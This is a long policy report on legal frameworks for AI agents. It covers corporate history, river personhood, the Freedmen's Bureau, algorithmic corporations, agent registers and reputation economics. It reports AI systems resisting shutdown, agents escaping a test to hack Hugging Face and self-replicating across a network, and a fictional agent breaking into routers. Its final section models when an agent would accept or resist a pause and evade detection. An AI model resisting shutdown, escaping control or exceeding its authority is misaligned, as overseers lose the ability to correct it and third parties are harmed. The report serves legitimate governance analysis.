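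The two sides are closer than they appear. From 1683, an English partnership's creditors had first claim on its assets, and the GmbH had entity shielding, which protected its assets from its members' creditors. The Ottoman steamship company had tradable shares but lacked that protection. The evidence for entity shielding is therefore stronger than the evidence for the corporation's full set of features. A legislature considering a new legal form for AI-run businesses should ask what it would do that a partnership, a trust or an ordinary company cannot.

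### What the order of events supports

Britain gave the public a way to look up a company and its members before it limited those members' liability for the company's debts. This is the best historical support for registering AI agents or AI-run companies before granting them any protection from liability. It doesn't prove that registration must come first, because New York offered registration and a cap on shareholders' losses together in 1811, though only to small manufacturers with a fixed lifespan. Older chartered companies had limited liability without a general register, but the Crown or Parliament had approved each one individually. In all three arrangements, limited liability came with some public record or official decision.

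Much of the regulation came only after serious harm. Compulsory bank audits followed the Glasgow failure, the railway commission followed years of complaints from farmers, and the securities laws followed the crash. One defence of waiting is that legislators learn from failures. Parliament guessed at accounting rules in 1844, changed its mind in 1856 and took several more decades to settle on lasting rules. Rules for AI companies written today could be just as wrong. But learning from failure is tolerable only if people can recover from the failures and have time to study them. The Banda islanders did not recover, and AI agents can act and multiply far faster than railways could expand.

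The comparison is weakest where it depends on people, because human officers ran all these companies. The register listed directors whom a creditor could find, and auditors could question managers. The 1909 judgment made a railway guilty by attributing to it what an employee had done and intended. Investigators also understood what a dishonest banker was likely to want, but an AI agent's aims are harder to guess. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. The model also began to suggest that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. An auditor who had found the insecure code would have had no reason to check for violent advice.

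Human officers did not prevent the conquest of Banda or the fraud in Glasgow, but the state could question and punish them afterwards. The Glasgow directors went to prison because prosecutors proved that they knew the balance sheets were false. If a company had no human officers, prosecutors would have to prove that someone outside it had known, or rely on an offence that does not require knowledge.

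## Legal rights with and without supporting bodies: rivers and freed people

Companies had owners and creditors with money at stake, who paid for most of the lawyers and accountants who made company law work. A river has no such people unless the law provides them. On 20 March 2017, a New Zealand Act to make the Whanganui River a legal person received royal assent, and the river's status changed some weeks later. On the same day, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. New Zealand had spent years negotiating who would represent its river and who would pay. The Indian judges named three officials but gave them no budget, and their ruling stayed in force for less than four months.

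### An office, a strategy and a fund for the Whanganui

*Creating legal rights for rivers* (O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones, 2018) traces Māori challenges to the government's control of the Whanganui River back to 1873. A 1903 law gave the Crown ownership of the beds of all navigable rivers. From 1971 a hydroelectric scheme diverted water from the Whanganui, and the Crown had not consulted Whanganui Iwi, the tribes who live along the river. The Crown and Whanganui Iwi signed a settlement in 2014.

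The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* put the agreement into law, made the river a legal person called Te Awa Tupua and transferred to it the parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned. A two-person office, Te Pou Tupua, acts as guardian. Tribes with interests in the river nominate one person and a minister nominates the other. The guardians must act in the river's interests. They speak for it in planning hearings, carry out a landowner's duties on its bed and award grants from its fund. They are not personally liable for what they do in good faith, and the Auditor-General audits them.

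A strategy group of up to 17 members writes a plan for the river's health. Its members represent tribes, councils, conservationists, farming, tourism and the hydroelectric company, among others. Officials who make decisions about the river under the main laws that govern it must "recognise and provide for" its status, and must state in writing how they have done so.

The sums come from Te Tari Whakatau's *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a summary by the government office that handles such settlements:

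| Purpose | Crown payment (NZ$) |
|---|---|
| Fund for the river's health, open to anyone with a project | 30 million |
| Support for the guardians and their advisers | 200,000 a year for 20 years |
| Setting up the strategy group and writing the plan | 430,000 |
| Redress to Whanganui Iwi | 81 million, plus interest |

The guardians have to award the $30 million through open competition, so they cannot simply spend it on their own lawyers or scientists, but they may use the income it earns for that purpose. At a return of 4%, the income would be $1.2 million a year, six times their annual grant.

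The Act also limits what the guardians can do. It creates no rights to water, so a company that wants to take water from the river needs a permit from the regional council but not the guardians' consent. Existing permits continue, and Genesis Energy's power scheme has a licence until 2039. O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones write that the scheme diverts 82% of the river's headwaters, while Genesis says it takes an average of 20% of the whole river's flow.

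### What has changed on the river

The first two guardians took office in September 2017 (Finlayson and Albert, 2017, *First Te Pou Tupua appointed*). The strategy group did not begin work until 2019 and took more than four years to write its plan (Ellis, 2023, *New strategy for wellbeing of Whanganui River to be unveiled*). In July 2024, a detailed action plan was still to come (Te Ao Māori News, 2024, *Whanganui River iwi take next steps to restore Te Awa Tupua*).

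A footbridge provides the clearest example of changed behaviour. Gerrard Albert, who led the negotiations for Whanganui Māori, told Perry (2022), in *Whanganui River's personhood status offers hope to Māori*, that the local council had assumed it could build the bridge as usual, without first consulting the tribe and the community. The finished bridge sat in a field during two years of delays while residents, who had little objection to the bridge itself, pressed for protected fishing areas, speed limits and toilets. When the council later planned port works costing about $50 million, the tribe led the project.

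Evidence of cleaner water is harder to find. The regional council's monitoring in 2022 showed that suspended sediment was the river's biggest problem, and the Department of Conservation was still discussing high sediment levels with local people in November 2024. Te Tumu Paeroa's *Whanganui River project weaves people together* describes plans to add about 31,000 more plants to the catchment in winter 2025. Such work may well help, but the council had been working with farmers to reduce erosion since about 2004, long before the Act.

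Funding remains a difficulty. According to RNZ's *'This is a reform'*, the new strategy still had to secure government investment. On the neighbouring Whangaehu River, which has a similar partnership board, councillors approved nearly $350,000 a year in partnership funding by only seven votes to six (Ellis, 2026, *Horizons approves Whangaehu partnership funding by slim majority*). The Whanganui guardians have a 20-year grant, so they don't depend on that kind of vote. But if the grant stays fixed and prices rise by 2.5% a year, the last payment will buy what $125,000 bought at the start.

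Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, objects that the Act consults Māori while leaving decisions with the state. The rules on water support this objection, because the guardians can comment on an application to divert the river but cannot refuse it. The footbridge shows that ignoring a duty to consult can still have consequences. Both points may soon need revision, because the Act works largely through duties on officials who apply the Resource Management Act 1991. The New Zealand Government's *New planning laws receive Royal assent* (2026) announced that law's replacement in September, though councils are still using the old law during the transition. The weight of the river's status afterwards will depend on how the new system takes over those duties.

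### Guardians who did not want the job

The Uttarakhand High Court wanted to save the Ganges and Yamuna, which it called sacred and in danger of losing "their very existence". It treated the rivers as minors and chose three guardians for them: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's chief secretary and its advocate general.

All three guardians kept their government jobs. A guardian might therefore have had to sue their own employer for failing to stop pollution, while relying on staff and money it controlled. The ruling also gave the rivers the rights of a "living person", which led to odd claims. Right Now's *Could giving rights to rivers be the next step forward* recounts that someone filed a police report saying the Ganges had been murdered.

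The state government appealed, arguing that the guardians' responsibilities were unclear because the rivers run through other Indian states and the Ganges continues into Bangladesh. It also asked whether flood victims could claim damages from the chief secretary. On 7 July 2017, 109 days after the ruling, India's Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal and suspended the ruling in the meantime. The order did not decide whether a river can be a legal person.

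O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones argue that a river's rights have force only if someone has the job of acting for it, has the money and expertise to do so, and is independent enough to take unpopular action. The Whanganui guardians met these conditions on paper, while the Indian guardians mostly did not. The comparison was published in 2018, before New Zealand's strategy group existed, but later events mostly fit it. It cannot show that the Indian ruling failed for lack of money, because the ruling ran into problems over borders and liability before any guardian had tried to use it.

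### Lake Erie and the Mar Menor

In 2014 toxic algae in Lake Erie left about half a million people around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for three days. Farm fertiliser feeds these algae. In February 2019 Toledo's voters adopted the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let any resident sue on its behalf. The law set up no office or fund and did not define what would violate the lake's rights.

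A farm partnership sued the next day, and the state of Ohio joined the case. In February 2020 a federal judge, Jack Zouhary, struck the measure down because it didn't make clear to farmers how much fertiliser was too much, and because the city had tried to govern a watershed that extends far beyond its borders. The judge pointed out that Madison, Wisconsin, restricts phosphorus fertiliser with an ordinary local law. An agency with power to publish limits might have fixed the vagueness, but no Toledo agency could have regulated farms in other counties.

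In September 2022, Spain's parliament gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a large saltwater lagoon in Murcia. Farm runoff had contributed to mass deaths of fish there, and more than 600,000 people had signed a petition for the law. Spain created three bodies to look after the lagoon: a committee of officials and citizens to represent it, a monitoring commission and a scientific committee. Anyone may also sue in the lagoon's name, and a claimant who wins recovers the full cost of the case.

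The party Vox challenged the law, and Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024. But the government did not issue detailed rules for the three bodies until 2025, so for more than two years the lagoon's rights had little of the promised institutional support. The government had also started a separate €484 million restoration programme before the law passed, so if the lagoon recovers, it will be hard to tell how much the law contributed.

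### An office with water of its own

The Australian state of Victoria gave a public body control of water without declaring that rivers have rights. A minister had held the water set aside for the environment and, during a severe drought, had come under political pressure over how to use it. In 2010 the state created the Victorian Environmental Water Holder, which has three commissioners and a small staff. It owns rights to water held in dams, and each year it decides whether to release that water into rivers, send it to wetlands or trade it. A levy on water users pays for its work. O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones report that other traders respect its rights and that both main political parties support it.

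The Victorian body can send water down a river, while the Whanganui guardians can only ask others to leave water in theirs. If a legislature created guardians for AI systems, it could borrow Victoria's levy and New Zealand's protection from personal liability. It would also have to say which decisions the guardians could make alone, because an office with money but no such power may be able to do little except delay things.

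A dedicated guardian is not always necessary. Ecuador's 2008 constitution lets anyone go to court to enforce the rights of nature. O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones found that few early cases succeeded and that local officials often could not carry out the judgments. In 2021, however, Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on those rights to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. The forest had no guardian's office, but people were willing to sue on its behalf and the court had the authority to cancel permits.

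### The Freedmen's Bureau

This report includes the history of people freed from slavery in the United States only because it shows what can happen to legal rights when officials stop enforcing them. Freed people were human beings whose claim to rights needed no institution to justify it, and the report does not liken them to AI.

The Union's victory in the Civil War ended slavery for nearly four million people. In March 1865 Congress created the Freedmen's Bureau within the War Department, to operate until one year after the war. In 1866 Congress extended the Bureau's term over President Andrew Johnson's veto. The Civil Rights Act of the same year gave Black citizens the same rights as white citizens to make and enforce contracts, own property, sue and give evidence. The historian Eric Foner estimates that the Bureau never had more than 900 agents in the South, or about one for every 4,400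 freed people.

Many southern courts would not hear a Black witness against a white defendant, so Bureau agents decided disputes themselves. In some places an agent sat alone, and in others he sat with one member chosen by white planters and one chosen by freed people. Agents heard complaints about unpaid wages and violence, and could call on any nearby soldiers to enforce a decision. The Bureau usually returned cases to state courts once those courts agreed to admit Black testimony, but this did not make the courts fair. In Texas, prosecutors charged about 500 white men with murdering Black people in 1865 and 1866, and juries convicted none.

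Agents also supervised the yearly contracts under which freed people worked on plantations. Southern legislatures had passed laws called Black Codes to keep these workers in place. Under Mississippi's code, a worker who left before the contract ended lost the wages already earned that year and could be arrested. An agent could tell a planter to pay what the contract promised, but some agents put more effort into getting crops planted and pushed freed people to sign contracts on poor terms.

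Freed people would have had more bargaining power with land of their own. The Bureau controlled about 850,000 acres of abandoned or confiscated land in 1865, and Congress had authorised it to rent out plots of up to 40 acres with an option to buy. Johnson pardoned former Confederates and ordered the Bureau to give most of the land back.

The Bureau had more success with schools. It provided buildings, transport and protection, while northern charities and freed people themselves paid for many of the teachers. In July 1870 it counted 2,677 day and night schools with 149,581 pupils. Historians often quote a larger total of 4,239 schools and 247,333 pupils, which includes Sunday schools. Even by the larger count, most Black children in the South had no school place.

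### The Freedman's Savings Bank

Congress chartered the Freedman's Savings Bank on the day it created the Bureau. The bank was private, but Bureau agents promoted it, and many depositors believed the government guaranteed their money. At first the bank had to keep most deposits in government bonds. In 1870 Congress allowed it to lend against land, and its managers in Washington made bad loans, some to their own associates.

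The Freedman's bank failed in June 1874, owing nearly $3 million to 61,144 depositors, or about $49 each. For a farm worker this could be several months' pay. Depositors who could prove their claims eventually received up to 62% of their money, and many others got nothing. When the City of Glasgow Bank failed four years later, its depositors lost nothing because its shareholders had to cover its debts. The Freedman's bank had no shareholders, and its trustees had none of their own money at risk. Congress had reserved a right to inspect the bank's books but made little use of it.

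The economists Luke Stein and Constantine Yannelis (2020) found that, while the bank was open, access to a branch made Black families more likely to have children in school, to be literate and to own property. They found no such effect where the bank had planned a branch but never opened it, which makes it less likely that the gains arose simply because the bank chose more prosperous towns.

### After federal enforcement ended

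The Bureau stopped most of its work at the end of 1868, gave up its schools in 1870 and closed in 1872. Black southerners kept their rights for a time. Congress had created the Department of Justice in 1870, and over the next two years federal prosecutors and soldiers broke up much of the Ku Klux Klan. Black men voted in large numbers and held office, and the new state governments set up public schools.

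Federal protection then weakened. In 1873 white attackers killed at least 60 Black men, and perhaps more than twice that number, at Colfax, Louisiana. Prosecutors obtained three convictions, which the Supreme Court threw out in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), partly on the ground that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states and not private individuals. In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the soldiers protecting the last Republican governments in the South. Although the Fifteenth Amendment still forbade racial discrimination in voting, Southern states later imposed literacy tests, poll taxes and other rules that officials used to keep Black citizens from voting. In Louisiana, the number of Black registered voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 5,320 in 1900.

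The Bureau's closure cannot by itself explain what followed, because the loss of northern political support that helped to close it also helped to end the prosecutions and withdraw the troops. Organised violence could also defeat institutions that were still running. In May 1866 white mobs in Memphis killed 46 Black people and burned 12 schools, although the city had a Bureau office and a garrison. The campaign against the Klan is better evidence that enforcement mattered, because violence fell when prosecutors and soldiers acted, while the laws stayed the same and white opposition changed little.

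Some gains lasted because other bodies took them over. Howard and Fisk universities, which opened with the Bureau's help, had their own trustees and still operate. State schools for Black children also survived, although they were segregated and badly underfunded. The share of Black Americans who could not read or write fell from about 80% in 1870 to 45% in 1900.

Property and contract rights also held up better than voting rights. The historian Melissa Milewski examined about a thousand civil cases between Black and white southerners that reached eight state supreme courts between 1865 and 1950, and found that Black litigants won more than half. Lawyers had thought these cases worth appealing, so they are weak evidence about the many people who never got to court. Judges could also rule for a Black landowner in a single dispute without threatening white control of the state.

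In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Jackson Giles asked the Supreme Court to order Alabama officials to register him and thousands of other Black citizens to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that if the state's white population meant to keep them from voting, a court order would achieve nothing. Giles would have to seek help from the legislature or from Congress, but he could not vote in the elections for Alabama's members of Congress.

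## Registers and records: finding the agent that acted

A guardian can identify a river by its location, and a creditor can identify a company by its registration number. An AI agent is harder to identify because it can split into copies, merge with others or disappear halfway through a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026) illustrates the legal problem with a story set in 2030. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wrote the paper with Goldstein and Salib, who also made the case for private-law rights.

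In the story, an assistant called Claude 6.1-Agent offers to speed up a home internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a network service built on GPT-7, another company's model, while a group of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The household has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, which the FBI agents call a felony. Some AI agent had found routers with default passwords and logged in.

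The assistant investigates without success. The Qwen agents shut down months ago, and MeshBoost, the mapping service they had consulted, denies responsibility. Something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, and nobody admits to running it. It is also unclear how many AI actors the story contains. The assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen, and the Qwen agents might be separate actors or extensions of whatever sent them.

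### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity is a link from an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation. Banks already keep a similar link when they check who is behind an account. This link will be hard to establish for AI agents, partly because everyone who uses them risks being sued and would prefer their agents to be hard to trace. Another reason is that starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

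Supporters of the tool position need only thin identity, since they want to hold humans responsible. Arbel and colleagues think this would leave too much harm undeterred. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage under a legal system that can punish Walmart but not the employee. Walmart should pay if better screening would have prevented the killings, but often only the employee knew what was coming. Someone who uses an AI agent is in a similar position to Walmart, because checking every step the agent takes would defeat the purpose of having one.

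To deter an AI agent itself, a court needs thick identity, which is a way to distinguish AI actors as lasting units with stable goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and sign her property over to Betty. The law has to treat the twins as two people in the first case and as a single unit in the second.

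Copies of an AI could be like either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when warned in a prompt that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as at least a partial substitute for themselves. But engineers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights, and two copies may behave alike but have different goals.

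### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid that question with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. The owners must identify themselves when they register it, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is recorded. Argentina's government, by contrast, proposes to allow companies without humans. The A-corp receives a number and holds private-law rights in its own name.

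The owner then gives a managing AI a master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. The register publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. Web browsers use the same method to check that a website is genuine.

The manager can pass limited permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. In the home-network story, the household's assistant might run "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". It could let one copy view the network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. GPT-7 could read the settings and give advice, while the Qwen agents could only list nearby routers. A bank or shop would check that a token was valid and covered the transaction, but would not need to know which copy was using it or whether that copy would exist in an hour.

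An investigator can trace each signed action to its token, then to the AI that issued the token, and from there to the master key, the company and its owners.

Anything an AI does with the company's credentials counts as the company's own act. An ordinary employer can sometimes argue that an employee was acting outside the job, but an A-corp could not argue this about its AI, because the law would not recognise the AI as an actor separate from the company.

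The register could also publish each agent's limits, which might have prevented the café dispute. If the café's purchasing agent had been limited to $500 of tableware, the wholesaler's system would have rejected the $9,000 order, as a card terminal rejects a payment above the cardholder's limit, and no judge would have had to interpret "restock the kitchen". The owner would still have to choose limits that stopped the agent from buying ovens but let it do its job.

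Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not ask who the other party is. They would eventually require AI agents that act in public to use an A-corp, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A shop would not usually learn the owner's name, just as a merchant can accept a card while the bank keeps the customer's details.

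### Why an AI might guard its keys

The A-corp gives plaintiffs one entity to sue. It provides thick identity only if the AIs that control the company share its goals, and Arbel and colleagues expect this to happen without any official checking. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad permissions to an AI with other goals may lose everything, because that AI could spend the company's money or break the law and have a court take the money.

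Suppose one Claude agent holds the master key and wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport, and trust it with more if it does that well, but it would not hand over the master key. Arbel and colleagues compare this to how founders choose partners who share their aims but hire stock clerks who don't have to share them.

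Managers will make mistakes, but competition should drive badly run companies out of business. A company whose AIs pursue conflicting goals wastes its money, can no longer pay for computing power and stops running. The survivors should be companies that pursue consistent goals, so a fine on such a company would reach the AIs that decide what it does.

With A-corps in place, the FBI would begin by asking whose token build 3847.20b had used. If the token belonged to #47291, the household's company would be liable for the break-in, and the householder might be too if carelessness had contributed to it. If it belonged to an A-corp that MeshBoost ran, the householder would probably not be liable. But a router with a default password doesn't require a token, so the build could have logged in without one.

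For that part of the problem, better access controls might do more than a new kind of company. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software architecture already addresses several worries about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. In a client-server system, a program sends requests and the server decides which ones to accept. A server with proper access controls can refuse an AI agent even if nobody knows who owns it.

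### Short horizons, hidden goals and stolen computers

An AI has reason to protect the company's money only while it still needs that money. Once the agent has booked the Istanbul flight, a judgment three months later takes away nothing it wants. A manager with longer-term goals could supervise such agents, but an owner could also set up an A-corp for a single job. Arbel and colleagues recognise a related difficulty, that owners could take out all the company's money as dividends. They suggest that owners might let the AIs spend some of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary.

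Competition also rewards companies that make money, whether or not they obey the law. Suppose breaking into a neighbour's network earns a company 10 and a judgment costs it 60. If victims trace one in ten break-ins, the expected cost is only 6, and companies that break in will outgrow the others. If signatures raised the odds to one in five, the expected cost would be 12, more than the break-in earns.

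There is little evidence yet on how AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues report that language models change their behaviour as the expected payoffs change in an online simulation they built. By contrast, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that sanctions in a simulated town of Grok agents did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. However, they tested only one model, used a prompt that set up the main offender to cause conflict, and were evaluating a protocol they had helped design.

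An AI might also run a company honestly for years to build up resources for a hidden purpose. Careful control of the keys would not expose this, because every AI with broad permissions might share that purpose. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could at least see and seize the AI's wealth, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order they profit from. That is better than the AI hoarding resources in secret, provided somebody notices the danger before the company can defy a court.

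The argument is weakest where an AI can take what it needs. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the incident that Suleyman used as a warning. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had hacked into its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. About 700 of them carried out the attack, and none needed a bank account or a signed contract.

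An AI can also keep running on computers it has hacked. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four out of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into. Arbel and colleagues expect an escaped AI to struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer registered customers whom they can sue. That preference would not hinder an AI that could steal computing power instead.

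### What other registers would record

The A-corp is an ambitious design, but a government could register agents without creating a new kind of company. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments should build registration systems for autonomous agents as well as write rules for them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes one of the simplest approaches, which is to give identifiers to individual running copies of a system. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration modelled on company law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) would link each agent to a legal person and to machine-readable documents that set out what the agent may do.

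| Design | What goes on record | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* | An identifier for a running copy, possibly with documents about the system | None by itself, but it gives investigators and courts evidence |
| Werbach, basic tier | A unique identifier | The legal system can recognise the agent |
| Werbach, standard tier | The agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy | The deployer gains legal protections |
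| Werbach, full tier | The same details, a bond and a contract for settling disputes | Money and a procedure are available if something goes wrong |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | The responsible person and the documents that set the agent's authority | Software blocks an unauthorised act or refers it to a human |
| A-corp | Owners, public keys and permissions | The company owns property, makes contracts and answers in court |

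An identifier for each copy would help show whether an outsider had hijacked one of them. A user account cannot do this because it only separates one user's agents from another's. In the home-network story, identifiers would distinguish the eighteen Claudes, but they would not oblige anyone to pay or show whether the Claudes shared a goal.

Werbach thinks that legal protections would attract deployers and that the resulting records would let insurers price the risk, so the system could sustain itself without government mandates. That may work for businesses that want customers and insurance. People with something to hide would gain less from joining, which is why Arbel and colleagues want registration to be compulsory. Werbach would also use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Arbel and colleagues prefer ordinary software because designers of blockchain systems have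 often wanted to avoid identification and government involvement, and an A-corp needs both.

The proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* differs mainly in that each party's software would check a transaction against the agent's recorded authority before the agent acted. An unregistered agent could not transact with any business that used the system. The paper also cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that if a principal's liability depends on how much control it has over an agent, the principal may do better by exercising less. A record of what the principal authorised would make it harder for the principal to plead ignorance. But the paper acknowledges that a record the defendant wrote cannot settle what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so the problem of unforeseeable harm remains.

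The EU's AI Act already provides for a database of certain high-risk AI systems and their providers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the database probably leaves out most agents, and an entry does not restrict what a system does while running.

Registers will also have to work across borders, because an A-corp from Delaware might trade in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. *Agent Identity Registry System*, a draft on the website of the internet standards body IETF, proposes a network of registers that would give agents permanent identifiers. It has not been adopted as a standard.

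### Signatures that can be replaced

All digital certificates depend on sound cryptography. A bank can trust a signature only if nobody without the secret key could have produced it. Most digital signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that a large enough quantum computer could break. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published three post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand such attacks, and two of them cover digital signatures.

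A government starting a register now should use post-quantum signatures, since it has no old equipment to support. Arbel and colleagues cite an earlier US standard, FIPS 186-5, which covers RSA and elliptic-curve signatures but not post-quantum ones. Replacing it with a post-quantum standard would not change how an A-corp works. The statute should leave the choice of algorithm to regulations that officials can update quickly, because researchers may find a weakness in a standard that looks safe today.

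The A-corp's strict rule about signed acts makes this more urgent. Someone who forged the master signature could empty the company's account, and on a literal reading the law would treat the theft as the company's own decision, so the statute would need an exception for forgery. The register should also sign old entries again before the algorithm used to sign them becomes unsafe, or a defendant could dismiss a genuine entry as a possible fake.

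### When a bad record deters cheating

Identifying an agent also lets its future customers find out how it has behaved. Suppose an agent gains an amount *g* by cheating once, and then loses *c* in every later period because customers avoid it. If it gives each period a fraction δ (delta) of the weight of the one before, its future losses are worth:

δc + δ²c + δ³c + … = δc/(1 − δ)

The agent refrains from cheating if *g* is no greater than this sum.

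If an agent can gain $5,000 by keeping a customer's deposit and would then lose $1,000 of business a month, *g* is 5 and *c* is 1. The agent refrains only if δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If there is a 50% chance that the record of the cheating is lost before it reaches other customers, the expected loss halves and δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Doubling the gain to $10,000 would have the same effect.

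A record that might disappear in any month is a much weaker deterrent. If it has a 50% chance of surviving each month, the expected loss is at most $500 in the first month, $250 in the second and so on, for a total of at most $1,000, so even a perfectly patient agent would keep the $5,000. For the record to deter the agent, the monthly chance of survival multiplied by δ must be at least 5/6.

The formula also explains why short-lived agents are hard to discipline. An agent that expects to stop running tonight gives next month almost no weight, so its record hardly matters to it. The record may matter to an operator who wants to keep using the same name.

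*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon a damaged identity and start again. In the deposit example, an agent that could rebuild its reputation in four months would lose at most $4,000 by cheating, so it would cheat however patient it was. A good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because customers entrust more money to an agent they think is reliable. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct. A deposit of $2,000 would lower the patience needed to keep the agent honest (δ) from 5/6 to 3/4, but it would also tie up an honest agent's money.

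### Records that agents can erase or sell

Hadfield and Koh ask which records a register should make difficult to erase. They point out that permanent records, which the formula favours, have drawbacks. A permanent blacklist would punish an agent that broke a contract by accident as harshly as one that did so on purpose. Customers may also concentrate on a few agents with long, favourable histories, so that better newcomers never get a chance. They also cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which agents can manipulate their records. In this model, cooperation always breaks down if the agents are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they have medium lifespans.

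A register could therefore let minor breaches expire after a fixed time but prevent the agent or its operator from removing them sooner. In the example, a mark that expired after four months would not deter anyone from keeping the deposit, so the time limit has to depend on how much an agent could gain from a breach.

Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to trade their records. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, already allows a version of this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the standard's three registries, which hold identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. Someone could buy a trusted identity and use it to cheat customers who were relying on the previous owner's conduct.

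The feedback also comes from few addresses. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found only 21,872, equal to 7% of the number that had registered agents. On one blockchain, 108 addresses had written 29,626 entries, and on another a single address had written every entry. The paper concludes that these registries certify only that a record exists, not that it is meaningful. A public register could accept feedback only from customers with proof of a completed transaction, although an operator could still stage sales between its own agents.

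Privacy can make records harder to compile. The newsletter AI Frontiers describes a design from a workshop in which an agent registers with a third party that knows its principal, then shows other people only a code, like a licence plate, with a different code for each relationship. This protects the principal's privacy, but two shops could not tell that the same agent had cheated them both unless the third party combined their complaints.

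Leibo and colleagues suggest two ways to give agents' misconduct lasting consequences. A register could strike the agent off, much as medieval courts outlawed people by withdrawing the law's protection. The agent could no longer enforce its contracts and would have to trade informally, if at all. New agents could also inherit the reputation of the organisation that created them, which would stop an operator from escaping a bad record by starting another copy. This relies on thin identity, because the register has to identify the operator.

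### Merchants and their private judges

Medieval merchants needed to trust strangers from distant cities whom their own rulers could not easily punish. Hadfield and Koh cite a 1990 paper by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast that models private judges at the Champagne fairs in France. Before making a deal, a trader pays a judge to check whether the other party has an unpaid judgment. If that party then cheats, the trader can complain and the judge can award damages. The judge cannot force anyone to pay, but a merchant who refuses will find it hard to trade with anyone who checks the records.

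In the formula, the lost trade is *c*. The fees sustain the system, and traders have a reason to check beforehand because only those who do can bring a case. In the model, a judge who controls everyone's reputation can demand bribes by threatening to report a debt that doesn't exist, so the system works only if the judge values future fees more than a bribe. The operator of an agent register would face the same temptation.

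The historical evidence is disputed. In 2012 Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that public authorities, including the counts of Champagne, provided much of the contract enforcement at the fairs. If they are right, private records worked alongside courts that could use force. Coming back under a new name was also much harder for merchants than it is for software.

### Reputation and accepting a pause

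An agent with a valuable record might also let humans switch it off for a while, because it could lose the benefits of that record if it resisted and was caught. Wulf Kaal, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, makes this argument in a paper summarised by Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), setting aside whether agents should have legal rights. The argument holds only if enough of what the agent wants can wait, and if its record and whatever it needs to resume will still be there afterwards.

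Suppose the agent earns 1 in every period while it keeps its record, and δ is 10/11, so continuing without interruption is worth 11. If the agent resists a pause, it has a 60% chance of going undetected and otherwise loses its record, so resisting is worth 6.6. Accepting a pause of three periods is worth about 8.3, so the agent accepts. Accepting a pause of ten periods would be worth only about 4.2, so the agent would resist. Kaal likewise concludes that the prospect of an indefinite pause weakens the incentive to comply and can reverse it.

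The record must also survive the pause. In this example, the agent would resist even a three-period pause if it thought there was more than about a 20% chance that someone would wrongly destroy its record during it. Kaal notes that this could happen by mistake or because somebody benefits. For instance, an operator facing a lawsuit might want to delete records that serve as both evidence and the agent's reputation. An independent register could keep a copy outside the operator's control and require notice and a reason before anyone deleted it.

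This protection requires few resources and does not depend on whether the agent is conscious. It works less well as agents get better at avoiding detection. If the chance of resisting undetected rose from 60% to 80%, resistance would be worth 8.8, and the agent would refuse even the short pause.

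## Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

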